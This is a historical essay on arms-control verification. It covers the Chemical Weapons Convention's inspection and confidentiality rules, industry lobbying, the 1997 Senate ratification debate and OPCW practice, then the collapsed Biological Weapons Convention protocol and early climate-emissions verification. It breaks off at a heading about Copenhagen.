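About 40 countries had been negotiating a ban on chemical weapons in Geneva since the early 1970s. In April 1984 Vice President George Bush presented an American draft there that included mandatory challenge inspections. Inspectors could have entered any military or government-owned site at 24 hours' notice, and the host could not have refused. The Soviet government objected that the state owned all its factories while most American ones were private, so the rule would expose far more of Soviet industry. The complaint was fair, and in 1986 the United States extended the proposal to private plants.

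In August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted mandatory challenge inspections without a right of refusal. That month the United States withdrew much of its own plan for inspecting missile sites, and it later had similar doubts about chemical inspections. In July 1991 the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan proposed letting a challenged state keep inspectors out of sensitive places if it offered other evidence. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) described a growing tendency in the US administration to favor a limited right of refusal, and attributed it mainly to fear of leaking national security information. Some developing countries gave the same reason for resisting intrusive inspections.

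The Office of Technology Assessment considered the need to shield military and intelligence sites a much greater problem in the talks than the chemical industry's trade secrets, though American negotiators often talked about the trade secrets. Companies did have secrets, and protecting them was a more respectable reason for caution than protecting a secret weapons program, but they were not the main cause of the American retreat on inspection.

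Negotiators finished the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 1992. A state facing a challenge inspection has no right to turn inspectors away, but it can negotiate what they see once they are inside. Britain had tested this approach, called managed access, in practice inspections at its own military bases.

### Why the companies joined the talks

Some American chemical companies made poison gas in the First World War, and the industry successfully lobbied the Senate against the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits the use of chemical weapons. The United States did not ratify the protocol until 1975. By then public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange in Vietnam had convinced chemical companies that military work could ruin their reputations.

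In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90 percent of American chemical capacity, came out in favor of a worldwide ban on chemical weapons. Its members no longer made these weapons, so a ban would cost them no business, and opposing one would look terrible. They also expected that if they stayed out of the negotiations, diplomats who knew little about chemical plants would write the inspection rules. Will Carpenter, a Monsanto executive who led the association's work on the treaty, later said the industry had managed to "bring the diplomats to reality."

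In September 1989 diplomats met representatives of about 95 percent of the world's chemical capacity at a conference in Canberra, Australia. An industry group that grew out of the conference then met regularly with the negotiators in Geneva.

In June 1991 the trade associations proposed opening every plant in the world that could make chemical weapons or their ingredients to random inspection. The draft convention concentrated on plants that made certain listed chemicals, and most of those plants were in Western countries. Under the proposal, each plant would face only a small chance of a visit, and companies in other regions would share the burden. The associations also hoped that routine inspections would make challenge inspections, which amount to public accusations, rare for their members.

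The US government at first liked the industry's proposal for a wider definition of the plants to be inspected. It then realized that this definition would expose some highly sensitive military facilities to routine visits, and American negotiators narrowed it. Some developing countries also wanted it narrower, to protect their young chemical industries. The final treaty covers many more plants than the earlier drafts but fewer than the industry had suggested.

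### Trial inspections

Countries taking part in the talks tested the draft rules in more than 200 trial inspections at their own plants and bases. The first American trial took place in February 1989 at an Akzo plant in West Virginia that made a commercial chemical that is also an ingredient of nerve agents. The company spent about 100 staff hours and $10,000 preparing for it. Industry representatives doubted that this figure was meaningful, since a real inspection by foreigners would follow different procedures.

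The second trial, in March 1990, was at a thiodiglycol plant in Baltimore owned by Alcolac. The company installed a locked container at the site to hold sensitive drawings and documents that the inspectors would need to see again on later visits. The inspectors left with some calculations and sketches for their report but no confidential drawings or operating instructions.

The third trial tested a challenge inspection with managed access at a Monsanto herbicide plant in Luling, Louisiana, in September 1990. The team included a Monsanto chemical engineer who did not know the plant and was assigned to spy on it. He learned enough from looking around and reading records to save a competitor significant time and money in developing the process. The Office of Technology Assessment called this a possible worst case. The engineer had two and a half days to spy, no inspection duties, and less supervision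 than the rest of the team. Even so, the trial is good evidence that a trained visitor could steal something valuable under rules designed to prevent it.

### What the treaty asks of a factory

The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how useful they are for weapons and how much industry needs them. It also covers plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, meaning most carbon compounds. The last column gives the estimates that Senator Joseph Biden, who supported the treaty, gave the Senate committee in 1997.

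| Group | Example | Notice of a routine visit | Length of visit | Expected in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: little or no commercial use | Sarin | 24 hours | Set for each plant | 11 facilities |
| Schedule 2: some commercial use | Thiodiglycol | 48 hours | Up to 96 hours | Fewer than 35 facilities |
| Schedule 3: made in large volumes | Phosgene | 120 hours | Up to 24 hours | About 100 facilities |
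| Other organic chemicals | Most carbon compounds | 120 hours | Up to 24 hours | Up to 1,800 companies |

The rules mostly don't apply to small users. A plant that makes a Schedule 3 chemical, for example, is open to routine inspection only if it produces more than 200 tons a year.

The treaty also limits how many routine inspections a country receives each year at plants in the last two groups:

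Maximum inspections = the smaller of 20 and 3 + 5% of declared sites

The United States, with about 1,900 such sites, would reach the limit of 20 inspections a year. If inspectors chose at random, each site would have about a 1 percent chance of a visit in any year and about 10 percent over ten years. A country with 40 sites could receive five inspections a year, or one for every eight sites. The limit therefore favored countries with large chemical industries.

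For plants in the first two groups, the government and the inspecting body normally negotiate a facility agreement, with the company's help. The agreement settles in advance which areas inspectors may enter, where they may take samples and which records they may read. If a plant's main secret is its catalyst, the agreement could let inspectors sample the raw materials and the finished product but not the mixture in between, which contains the catalyst. It could also let them take random samples from undeclared tanks connected to the reactor, to make it harder for the plant to divert chemicals there.

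Industry also obtained a separate annex on secrecy, which has the same legal force as the treaty's articles, according to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis*. The rules are in the *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that carries out the inspections. Inspectors may request only the information they need and may not record unrelated things they see. The state that supplies information can declare it confidential, and OPCW staff may then see it only if their work requires it. Staff sign secrecy agreements that remain in force for five years after they leave.

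The annex is weaker on what happens after a leak. The organization's director-general can discipline an employee and, in serious cases, can choose to waive the employee's immunity from prosecution. But an employee who stole secrets and had already gone home would face trial only if the government there was willing to prosecute. The organization accepts no liability, so a company that lost a secret could not claim damages from it.

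### A challenge inspection, step by step

A country that suspects another of making nerve agent at an undeclared plant can request a challenge inspection from the OPCW's director-general and its Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the part of the treaty that sets the procedure, requires the request to describe the suspected breach and include appropriate information behind the suspicion. The Council has 12 hours to vote, by a three-quarters majority, to block a request that is abusive or frivolous. The suspected country learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country. No citizen of either country may serve on the inspection team.

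Within 12 hours of the inspection team's arrival in the country, the host must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site. Within 24 hours of the arrival, it must accept the boundary that the accuser has drawn around the site or propose another that encloses the whole requested area. It must bring the team to the edge of the site within 36 hours of the arrival. If the host and the team still disagree about the boundary, they can negotiate for up to 72 more hours, after which the host's proposal stands. The host must let the inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival. Counting the 12 hours' notice, it may have five days to prepare, compared with about 39 hours from the notice for a declared chemical plant.

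While they wait, the inspectors may take air, soil and waste-water samples in a strip up to 50 meters wide outside the boundary. They may also check departing trucks, but not people or private cars. A cheater could therefore smuggle out a notebook or a flask, but removing a production line would be harder. Chemical traces would also be hard to remove in five days, since the Livermore results that worried companies suggest that traces can last for weeks.

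Before the inspectors go in, the host points out what it considers sensitive and unrelated to chemical weapons. It may remove papers, cover equipment, switch off displays and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking for scheduled chemicals or their breakdown products. If a site has 20 similar buildings, the host may ask the inspectors to pick, say, five to enter. In exceptional cases it may admit only one inspector to a room.

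The host must still address the suspicion. It could lift part of a machine's cover to show that it is not a reactor, or let the team look into a closed room from the doorway. The host and the team negotiate how much access is enough, so a stubborn host could make the inspection inconclusive, though its refusals would also attract suspicion.

The inspection can last up to 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it. The team then shows the host a preliminary report and tries to settle remaining questions. The final report may contain only facts relevant to compliance, and staff can remove sensitive details before anyone outside the OPCW and the inspected country sees it.

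### The Senate debate of 1997

President Bush's administration signed the treaty in January 1993, but the Senate had not approved it by early 1997. The treaty was due to take effect on April 29 with or without the United States. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, opposed it and held the hearing on its effects on business two weeks before that date.

Steve Forbes, a magazine publisher who had run for president the year before, told the committee that the treaty would hand American trade secrets to China and Iran "on a silver platter." Bailey said an inspector could take samples unnoticed by wiping a surface with a handkerchief or collecting air in a vial disguised as a pen.

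Frederick Webber, the president of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, replied that his members had tested the procedures repeatedly and found that the benefits far outweighed the costs. He pointed to facility agreements and to the personal liability of inspectors who leaked secrets. Neither was a complete answer. Bailey was worried about challenge inspections of places such as biotechnology firms and her own laboratory, and she noted that facility agreements are mainly for routine inspections. Inspectors would be liable only if the director-general waived their immunity.

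William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official who would oversee inspections of companies, relied on managed access and said that government escorts had procedures for controlling the instruments. Bailey answered that the samples in the mock inspections had come from outside the buildings. The treaty offers some protection against such sampling, though it would not stop an inspector with a hidden vial. The boundary must run at least 10 meters from any building, and the host can negotiate over sampling inside it. The propellant samples had come from less than 10 meters from a building.

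Helms reminded Webber of a 1989 speech in which Carpenter accepted that a good treaty would mean "significant losses of information that we consider confidential." Webber replied that the industry had since obtained the protections it needed. The rules had improved, but the Monsanto trial suggests that they could reduce such losses but not prevent them.

There was good evidence that an inspection could leak secrets, but much less evidence that spies would choose this route. A spy would have to get onto the right team, know what to look for and collect it while escorts watched. Bribing an employee would usually be easier. In a 1992 survey of industrial espionage, eight of the 11 chemical companies that responded reported attempts to steal their secrets, and current or former employees were involved in 37 percent of the incidents. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that victims were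 probably more likely to answer such a survey. It concluded that inspections might add only marginally to the existing threat. Experience with nuclear inspections was also reassuring, since Greco found only a few, minor allegations of misconduct against IAEA staff. Small specialty firms and weapons laboratories still had reason to worry, because a single leak could do them great harm.

The constitutional objection had a firmer basis. The Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant for a search, and a judge may issue one only if there is probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of wrongdoing in that place. Forbes wrongly told the committee that a country requesting an inspection would not have to give its reasons. The treaty does require reasons, but Bailey doubted that they would always satisfy an American judge, especially when the government might learn the location only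 12 hours before the inspectors landed.

Routine inspections raised a different problem because they involve no suspicion. The Supreme Court had allowed inspections without a warrant in closely regulated industries such as mining, but in 1981 it warned against visits so random or infrequent that an owner had no real expectation of them. A 1 percent chance of inspection per year comes close to that description. The industry had wanted random selection to spread the burden, but this made the inspections harder to defend in court. The treaty's allowance for constitutional limits was little help because it covers challenge inspections but not most routine ones, as the Office of Technology Assessment had pointed out in 1993.

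The worries about trade secrets and constitutional rights did not require the Senate to reject the treaty. The government expected most companies to consent to inspection and could get a warrant when one refused. *The chemical weapons conventional legal issues*, a paper from Argonne National Laboratory, treated both worries as legitimate but argued that American legislation could deal with them.

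The warnings about paperwork had the least evidence. Forbes claimed the treaty would burden up to 8,000 companies, including brewers and textile makers. The Commerce Department expected about 2,000 plant sites to report, more than 90 percent of them on a three-page form. Beer, wine and synthetic fibers were exempt. A refining company estimated that reporting would cost it $500,000 a year, although oil refineries were also exempt. Forbes was right that the treaty would affect makers of ballpoint pen ink, because it covers companies that use large amounts of thiodiglycol, which they use in the ink.

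The cost of hosting an inspection was less certain. Johnson guessed that one might cost Dixie Chemical $50,000, while another company, Sterling Chemicals, expected to spend at least $200,000 on preparation. If the chance of an inspection is 1 percent a year, Johnson's figure averages about $500 a year. But his main concern was losing a secret, and an average like this is of little use in judging that risk.

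Helms also questioned whether the association spoke for the whole industry. It had about 190 members, and many smaller companies had never heard of the treaty. When the government invited 2,400 companies to seminars about it in 1993, only 110 came. The association's members were also divided. Sterling's president wrote to Helms that giving foreign inspectors almost unlimited access to the company's processes was unacceptable, while another Sterling executive signed the association's letter supporting the treaty.

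The association also had a commercial reason to want ratification. After three years, members of the treaty would have to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it. In November 1996 Webber estimated that the United States could lose up to $600 million a year in exports. The association lowered its upper estimate to $227 million the following March, and at the hearing Webber said that the $500 million to $600 million figure covered both exports and imports. The changing numbers weakened his case, but the trade restriction still gave large exporters a reason to support ratification despite the risk to their secrets.

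The Senate approved the treaty on April 24, 1997, by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions. One required the government to get a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause, if a company refused a challenge inspection. For a routine inspection, an administrative warrant, which is easier to get, would be enough. Another condition tied American funding for the OPCW to the waiver of immunity for any employee who misused trade secrets, as FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* explained to companies at the time. The senators removed five stricter conditions, including a ban on inspectors from countries such as Iran.

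They also prohibited sending any sample collected in the United States to a laboratory abroad. This addressed part of Bailey's warning, though it could not stop an inspector from taking a sample secretly. It also conflicted with the treaty, which lets inspectors send a sample away for more sophisticated tests when on-site results are unclear. A country that had cleaned its reactors before a visit would be most likely to produce unclear results, and it could now cite the American example to justify keeping its samples at home.

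## 1997 to today: chemical inspections in practice, and the refusal of inspections for biology

In October 1998 Congress passed the law that applies the Chemical Weapons Convention inside the United States. The law included the ban on sending samples abroad. It also lets the president refuse a challenge inspection that "may pose a threat" to American security interests, although the treaty gives no country a right to refuse one. The law reduced the number of plants open to routine visits as well. American officials and companies had informally agreed with other governments that a mixture should count toward a plant's declaration if at least 30 percent of it was a Schedule 3 chemical. Congress raised the figure to 80 percent, so a plant making a 50 percent solution would not have to declare it.

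Amy Smithson writes in *Still Rudderless*, a critical review of the treaty's first two years, that the chemical industry had asked for none of this. Some officials defended the power to refuse inspections as ordinary protection against frivolous requests, and others said no president would ever use it. Smithson answered that the treaty already guards against frivolous requests and that other governments could copy even an unused power. By then, two other governments had told the head of the OPCW that they too would not let samples leave their countries.

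American escorts made the early inspections difficult. When one team arrived with the wrong electrical adapter, the escorts refused to lend it one or let it buy one, because borrowed adapters were not on the treaty's equipment list. At chemical weapons depots, American officials refused to let inspectors weigh large containers of poison, citing safety, although companies routinely weigh the same kind of container. Officials privately told Smithson that some containers were fuller than others, so weighing them would have exposed errors in the American declaration. The United States was destroying these weapons anyway, so the refusal mainly protected it from embarrassment. India later objected to weighing too, and Russia and South Korea repeated American arguments against tagging and sampling munitions almost word for word. Smithson's sources were anonymous, but the episode shows how an honest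 country can obstruct inspectors as a cheating one would, and give cheating countries arguments they can repeat.

### About 5,000 factories and 200 visits a year

The OPCW completed its 3,000th inspection of a chemical plant in August 2015 (OPCW, 2015). It has since carried out roughly 200 a year, with fewer during the pandemic, so the total should now be close to 5,000. Inspections in India fell from 25 in 2019 to seven in 2020, according to the country's treaty authority, NACWC. Inspectors visited 200 plants in 39 countries in 2025, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). The organization plans 210 visits for 2026 but warns that rising travel costs, poor security and restrictions in several countries may prevent some of them.

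The OPCW reported in the early 2010s that the treaty covered nearly 5,000 plants, about 85 percent of which made only unlisted organic chemicals. Inspectors made 130 visits to plants in this group in 2025, so each had about a 3 percent chance of a visit. The American Chemical Society's *CW Inspections* explains that inspectors mainly compare what they find with what the government declared.

Better targeting would help more than a modest increase in visits. An estimated 10 to 15 percent of these plants have flexible equipment that could easily switch to making weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *The 2008 Chemical Weapons Convention Review Conference* (2008). If inspectors made all 130 visits to the riskiest 15 percent, they would reach each of those plants about every five years instead of every 33. In 2008 the OPCW began using a selection formula that favors plants with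 advanced equipment, but member states had not agreed to declare the information needed to identify the riskiest. Developing countries were wary because more and more of the modern plants were theirs.

There is no public record of an OPCW inspector stealing a trade secret. The treaty set up a Confidentiality Commission to settle disputes over leaks, but it received none in its first 19 years, according to the OPCW (2016). In May 2024 its members were still practicing on invented cases, according to Melono's *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2024). This is good evidence that leaks have not caused open conflict, but weaker evidence that no leaks occurred, because a company may never learn why a competitor caught up and would need its government to take up the complaint.

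*Noordwijk meeting on CWC Implementation* (Feakes 1998) reported that industry speakers at a workshop in the Netherlands, a year after the treaty took effect, said confidentiality had become a much less important issue. Swiss officials had found secrets easy to protect as long as the company decided before a visit what was confidential. Similarly, under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations*, a company identifies its secrets to the government escorts, who may cover or remove whatever the inspection does not require. The regulations define secrets very broadly, including any chemical structure and any operating method.

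In 2008 the International Council of Chemical Associations reported in *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention* that it had no major problems with the OPCW's handling of business secrets. Its members represented about 80 percent of world production. The association had supported the treaty throughout and had some interest in calling it a success, and small specialty firms, which had the most to lose, may have had less say in the association's assessment. But a serious leak during more than ten years of inspections would have given the association strong reason to complain.

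Hackers may now be a greater danger to confidential information than inspectors are. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers near the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. Over about five months before March 2026, the OPCW blocked more than 17,000 suspicious emails and an advanced malware campaign. A successful intruder could steal such information from many companies and countries at once.

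### Testing a sample without learning the recipe

The American trials of the 1990s had shown that a sample could reveal a plant's products and ingredients. The OPCW responded with software that compares the mass spectrometer's readings with a library of chemicals relevant to the treaty and shows inspectors only the matches. If a sample contains 40 compounds, including a valuable catalyst and a trace of thiodiglycol, the inspectors see only the thiodiglycol.

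Inspectors usually analyze industrial samples at the plant, according to *The verification regimes implementation* (2024), while samples from suspected attacks go to at least two outside laboratories. Analyzing samples on site reduces the risk, raised in the Senate hearing, that someone will study the residue later. The OPCW prefers to have the company's own staff collect and analyze the samples.

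The restriction makes the test less useful. Smithson complained in 1999 that governments had "dumbed down" the equipment and that the library was incomplete. A weapon missing from the library produces no match, just as a harmless solvent would. Even a match may not show whether the sample holds a finished weapon or only an ingredient. A full laboratory analysis could answer both questions, but American law forbids sending the sample to a laboratory abroad.

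In 2008 companies still worried about samples, and ICCA warned of a newer problem with computer records. Operators now run many plants from a central control room, where computers record each reaction's time, temperature and pressure. These records can show what a plant has made, but they may also reveal exactly how the plant made it.

### The inspection nobody has requested

ICCA regards routine visits as a way to build confidence rather than catch violations, and thinks governments should pursue suspected violations through challenge inspections. Companies relied on challenge inspections, one half of the compromise, when they asked for mild routine visits. But the Arms Control Association reported that no government had requested a challenge inspection by April 2008, and no request has become public since.

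Washington has suspected several members of violations, which does not fit the idea that the threat of a challenge inspection deters cheating so well that nobody needs one. Donald Mahley, a senior State Department official, explained in 2008 that the United States feared the political consequences of an inspection that failed.

A made-up example shows why an accuser might worry about an inspection that finds nothing. Suppose a government is 80 percent sure that another is cheating, and that inspectors would have a 50 percent chance of finding proof if it were. The inspection would find nothing 60 percent of the time: 20 percent because the accused was innocent, and 40 percent because it had hidden the evidence. Cheating would then still be about 67 percent likely (0.4 divided by 0.6), but the accused government could announce that international inspectors had cleared it.

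An accuser must also present evidence, which may expose a spy or an intercepted telephone line, and it may expect a challenge in return. The United States would find it awkward to demand access that its own law allows it to refuse. Mahley's explanation has the most direct support because it comes from an official who worked on the policy, though an official would be less likely to volunteer the awkwardness of the American law. Jonathan Tucker, an American weapons expert, suggested that governments start with requests about small questions, such as whether a country should have declared a certain plant, but none has tried it. If governments made such requests often, a request would no longer be a public accusation, and a failed one would do less damage.

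In a recent example, the United States accused the Sudanese army of using chemical weapons and then imposed sanctions, and Sudan's government set up its own committee to investigate, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*. The governments involved chose to hold talks under the part of the treaty that also provides for challenge inspections. In March 2026 the OPCW's director-general said that no member had sent a sufficiently substantiated request for further action, and that he had no authority to act on his own.

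### Weapons that nobody declared

SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, recounts that Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined the treaty in 2013, although many governments believed that it had given up its whole chemical arsenal by 2016. From 2014 inspectors raised 26 problems with the Syrian declarations, but they could get Bashar al-Assad's government to resolve only seven. Critics of arms control had pointed to this gap between detecting a violation and doing something about it.

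Inspectors got real access only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. By March 2026 they had visited 20 of more than 100 possible sites, but the other 19 problems were still open. Even a cooperative government could not always preserve the evidence. The new authorities had agreed to show inspectors 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a military base near Aleppo, but they were gone when the team arrived in January 2026. Officials said the cylinders had reportedly ended up in a scrapyard. Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* describes another discovery later that year.

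In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed all of the chemical weapons it had declared, about 40,000 tons. Six months later someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the poison, and Britain held the Russian state responsible. Soviet chemists had developed the Novichok agents in secret, and one of the chemists, Vil Mirzayanov, had written about the program in 1992. Russia never declared the agents and denies having had such a program.

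Routine inspections would have had little chance of finding these agents. The treaty bans any toxic chemical made to harm people, but its lists determine what governments must declare in detail. The Novichok agents were not added to those lists until 2020. A government laboratory could also make enough for a murder without using the factories that inspectors visit. Ten years before Salisbury, the chemist Ralf Trapp warned in the Arms Control Association's collection that a state might develop a new agent while claiming to comply with the treaty.

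The industrial inspections still had some use. ICCA pointed out that a military program needs filling machines and storage tanks as well as a laboratory, and a plant large enough to supply an army is much harder to hide than a flask. The inspections were designed to keep commercial factories from becoming such plants. They provide almost no information about small quantities held by governments.

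A newer case raises the same difficulty. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine. The toxin was first found in a South American frog, but chemists can make it in a laboratory. It is more toxic than the nerve agent VX, yet it is not on the treaty's lists either. The director-general replied that any poison used to kill is a chemical weapon under the treaty, and left the response to member states.

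### Russian visitors at Pfizer

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but does not provide for inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built a huge weapons program, partly inside a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax killed at least 64 people in Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and according to Smithson, few countries apart from the United States disputed that story. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the program had existed.

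That September the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to visit one another's non-military biological sites, under a plan called the trilateral process. Visitors could take samples, interview staff and make recordings, as long as trade secrets were protected. The Western governments wanted access to civilian sites because the Soviet Union had hidden its weapons program in them. But the terms were reciprocal, so Russia could visit American civilian sites too, and many of the large biological plants among them belonged to drug companies.

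In early 1994 Russian officials visited Pfizer plants in Groton, Connecticut, and Terre Haute, Indiana. The US Army had built the Terre Haute plant during the Second World War to produce anthrax for bombs, and Pfizer had later made antibiotics there. The Russians reportedly treated leftover features of the old plant as signs that it could return to weapons work.

Pfizer therefore faced the risk that competitors might learn how it grew its microbes and that a foreign government might accuse it of preparing for germ warfare. There is no public evidence that the Russians took a trade secret, but the visits hardened the American drug industry's opposition to inspection. The American government had offered access to private plants in a bargain over military secrets, and the companies gained nothing from it. The visits achieved little, because Russia never opened its military biological institutes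 and the process broke down in the mid-1990s.

### The draft protocol of 2001

Negotiators in Geneva had meanwhile begun work on a protocol that would add inspections to the biological convention. By 1998, Feakes reported, they had settled on mandatory declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations, with a new organization to carry them out. In March 2001 their chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, presented a compromise text.

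Governments would have declared their biodefense programs, their most secure laboratories, vaccine plants and some other sites working with dangerous organisms. Inspectors would have made some visits to randomly chosen sites, with two weeks' notice and about two days at each. They could not have taken samples on these visits, and the host would have decided how much they saw. A country that suspected a violation could have asked for an investigation of a laboratory or of an unusual outbreak of disease. A majority of the new organization's executive council would have had to approve any laboratory investigation. The text also required strict protection of confidential information and let each government take its own protective measures.

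On July 25, 2001, Mahley, the chief American negotiator, rejected the text of the protocol and said that amendments could not fix it. The United States objected that the protocol would not catch violators but would endanger American biodefense work and trade secrets. It also feared that other countries would use the protocol to attack controls on exports of biological equipment. In Coe and Vaynman's model, inspections can be both too weak and too intrusive, though some critics thought the two objections contradictory. If inspectors must see a great deal to catch a cheat, even the minimum access they need may be more than a country can safely allow.

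The protocol's defenders disputed this. The United States had accepted chemical inspections that allowed sampling and gave hosts much less control, and it had pressed for many of the limits that made the biological visits weak. The defenders thought declarations and visits would make it harder to hide a program inside a civilian institute, as the Soviet Union had, because the government would have to keep its story consistent. They did not expect a two-day visit to prove a country innocent. An international investigation could also have tested the Soviet account of Sverdlovsk years before Yeltsin's admission.

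The argument that visits under the protocol would not expose trade secrets was strong, because visitors who take no samples and see only what the host permits are unlikely to learn much about a manufacturing process. The American government had more reason than the companies to fear the protocol, because its own biodefense work was more exposed. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ production plant in Nevada from commercially available parts. The government called both projects defensive, but it would have had trouble explaining them to inspectors, since other countries could have called similar work defensive too.

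But the Nevada plant also supported the American argument about detection. If a few people could assemble such a plant from ordinary equipment without attracting notice, visits to declared sites would probably have missed a similar plant in another country. So the government both doubted that inspection would work and wanted to protect its own projects, and the public evidence does not show which mattered more.

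### Why the chemical compromise did not carry over

The value of the secrets explains only part of the difference. Tanzman and Kellman (2000), in *Collecting Information at the National Level for Declaration*, write that chemical, biotechnology and drug companies all invest heavily in research, and that a small improvement in a process can give any of them an advantage. A specialty chemical firm had as much reason as many drug companies to fear that inspectors would expose its secrets.

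Samples are a bigger difference. A drop of chemical product may help a competitor work out the recipe, but the competitor must still reproduce it. A few living cells from a drug company's fermenter contain the valuable strain itself, and a competitor can grow more of them. A strain resembles the weights of an AI model in this respect. Inspectors could test only for the genes of listed germs, much as the chemical software ignores unlisted substances, but the company would still have to make sure that no cells left the building. The draft protocol avoided this danger on random visits by excluding samples.

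Test results are also harder to interpret for biology. Sarin does not occur in nature, so finding it in a pesticide plant would require an explanation. But anthrax bacteria live in soil in many parts of the world, and a vaccine laboratory may have good reason to keep them. A weapons maker can start with a tiny seed stock, grow what it needs within days and sterilize the equipment afterwards, so there may be no stockpile to find.

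Inspection can still uncover a large biological program. American and British experts who toured Biopreparat institutes in 1991 saw explosion chambers and production capacity that made little sense for civilian research. UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported tons more growth medium, the food on which bacteria multiply, than its hospitals could use. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had produced biological weapons. But the inspectors in Iraq had years to work and powers that no country would grant voluntarily.

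The chemical industry also had much more time and reason to help than the drug industry did. Its American association had backed a ban nearly 15 years before negotiators finished the treaty. The main American drug industry association became closely involved only in the 1990s, when the government was already discussing visits with the Russians, and it opposed routine visits of any kind. Non-members of the chemical treaty risked being cut off from some trade, while drug companies had little commercial reason to support the draft biological protocol.

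Involving drug companies earlier would probably have produced rules they trusted more. But it would not have solved the problem of finding a small hidden laboratory or made the US government more willing to declare its secret biodefense projects. These two obstacles seem more important than the companies' objections, although the companies made it easier for the government to refuse inspections.

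### Twenty-five years without inspectors

The American rejection ended the negotiations because the group worked by consensus. That December the United States proposed disbanding the group, and angry delegates suspended the convention's review conference for almost a year. Later meetings covered subjects such as laboratory security and disease surveillance, on which governments could cooperate without a new treaty. In 2009 the Obama administration said it would not revive the protocol either, because it doubted that any such system could verify compliance.

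In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running military biological programs in Ukraine. The United States and Ukraine denied it. Russia asked the UN Security Council to investigate, but only China voted with it. Because there was no standing inspectorate to examine the laboratories, governments judged the charge largely by how much they trusted Russia.

In December 2022 the convention's members set up a working group to consider ways to strengthen it, including possible verification measures. In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention and develop an AI verification system for it. He did not say what data the system would use or who would have to provide them. The working group had aimed to finish by the end of 2025 but could not agree on a package. In 2026 the convention still had no inspectors.

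## 2007 to 2026: China, Copenhagen and the review of emissions reports

Weapons inspectors look for things that a government or company has promised not to have. Every country emits greenhouse gases legally, so reviewers under a climate agreement check how much each one emits. Governments calculate their national totals, mostly from energy statistics, rather than measuring them directly. Reviewers spend far more time checking tables than visiting power plants.

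For each fuel, the basic calculation is:

Emissions = amount burned × emission factor

The emission factor is the amount of gas released by one unit of fuel. Suppose a country burns 100 million tonnes of coal, each tonne holds 21 gigajoules of energy, and each gigajoule releases 95 kilograms of carbon dioxide. The country then emits about 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from coal. The fuel total can be wrong because small mines may not report everything they sell, and the emission factor can be wrong because wet or stony coal contains less carbon than good coal. Farms, landfills and forests need separate calculations, which are usually less certain.

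Climate negotiators use the term MRV for the measurement, reporting and verification of emissions and of actions to cut them. Verification here mostly means that outsiders question a government's own figures. They don't need to see a reactor vessel or a missile, so most military and commercial objections to inspection don't apply. China still resisted verification at the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, and the dispute nearly prevented any agreement.

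### The wording agreed at Bali

The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the 1992 treaty under which governments negotiate on climate, gives states "common but differentiated responsibilities." Rich countries had emitted most of the greenhouse gases and were to act first. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets only for rich countries, and the United States never ratified it.

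Rich countries, including the United States, already had to submit emissions inventories every year and undergo in-depth reviews of their wider climate reports. A 2007 decision reprinted in the LDC Group's *UNFCCC Decisions and Documents for Least Developed Countries* treats those documents as the main basis for judging whether these countries kept their commitments. China had far lighter duties and submitted its first inventory, for 1994, in 2004.

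In December 2007 governments met in Bali to plan the next agreement. UNFCCC's *Bali Action Plan* (2007) asked developed countries for "measurable, reportable and verifiable" commitments or actions. Developing countries would take actions suited to their circumstances, with foreign technology, money and training, "in a measurable, reportable and verifiable manner." That last phrase could apply to the actions, the foreign help, or only the actions that received help. India had asked for this word order in the final hours so that outsiders would check the help as well. The American delegation objected but gave way when other delegations criticized it.

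China interpreted its duty narrowly. In its view, other countries could check the actions they paid for, but actions China funded itself were a domestic matter. In November 2009 it promised to cut its carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of economic output, by 40 to 45 percent between 2005 and 2020. The Washington Times (2009) reported that Xie Zhenhua, a senior planning official, said China would hold itself to account and the goal would not be binding or open to foreign verification.

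An intensity target does not cap emissions. Harris (2010) notes in *China and Climate Change* that China's emissions doubled between 1991 and 2006 while its carbon intensity fell by 44 percent, because the economy grew even faster. Checking such a target requires statistics on both output and emissions. Suppose output and emissions were both 100 in 2005, and the government reports output of 290 and emissions of 165 for 2020. On these figures, intensity has fallen by 43 percent and the target is met. If actual emissions in 2020 were 10 percent higher than reported, the fall would be only 37 percent. Overstating 2020 output by 10 percent would have the same effect. But if the government had understated emissions by the same share in both years, the percentage fall would not change.

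### Two weeks in Copenhagen

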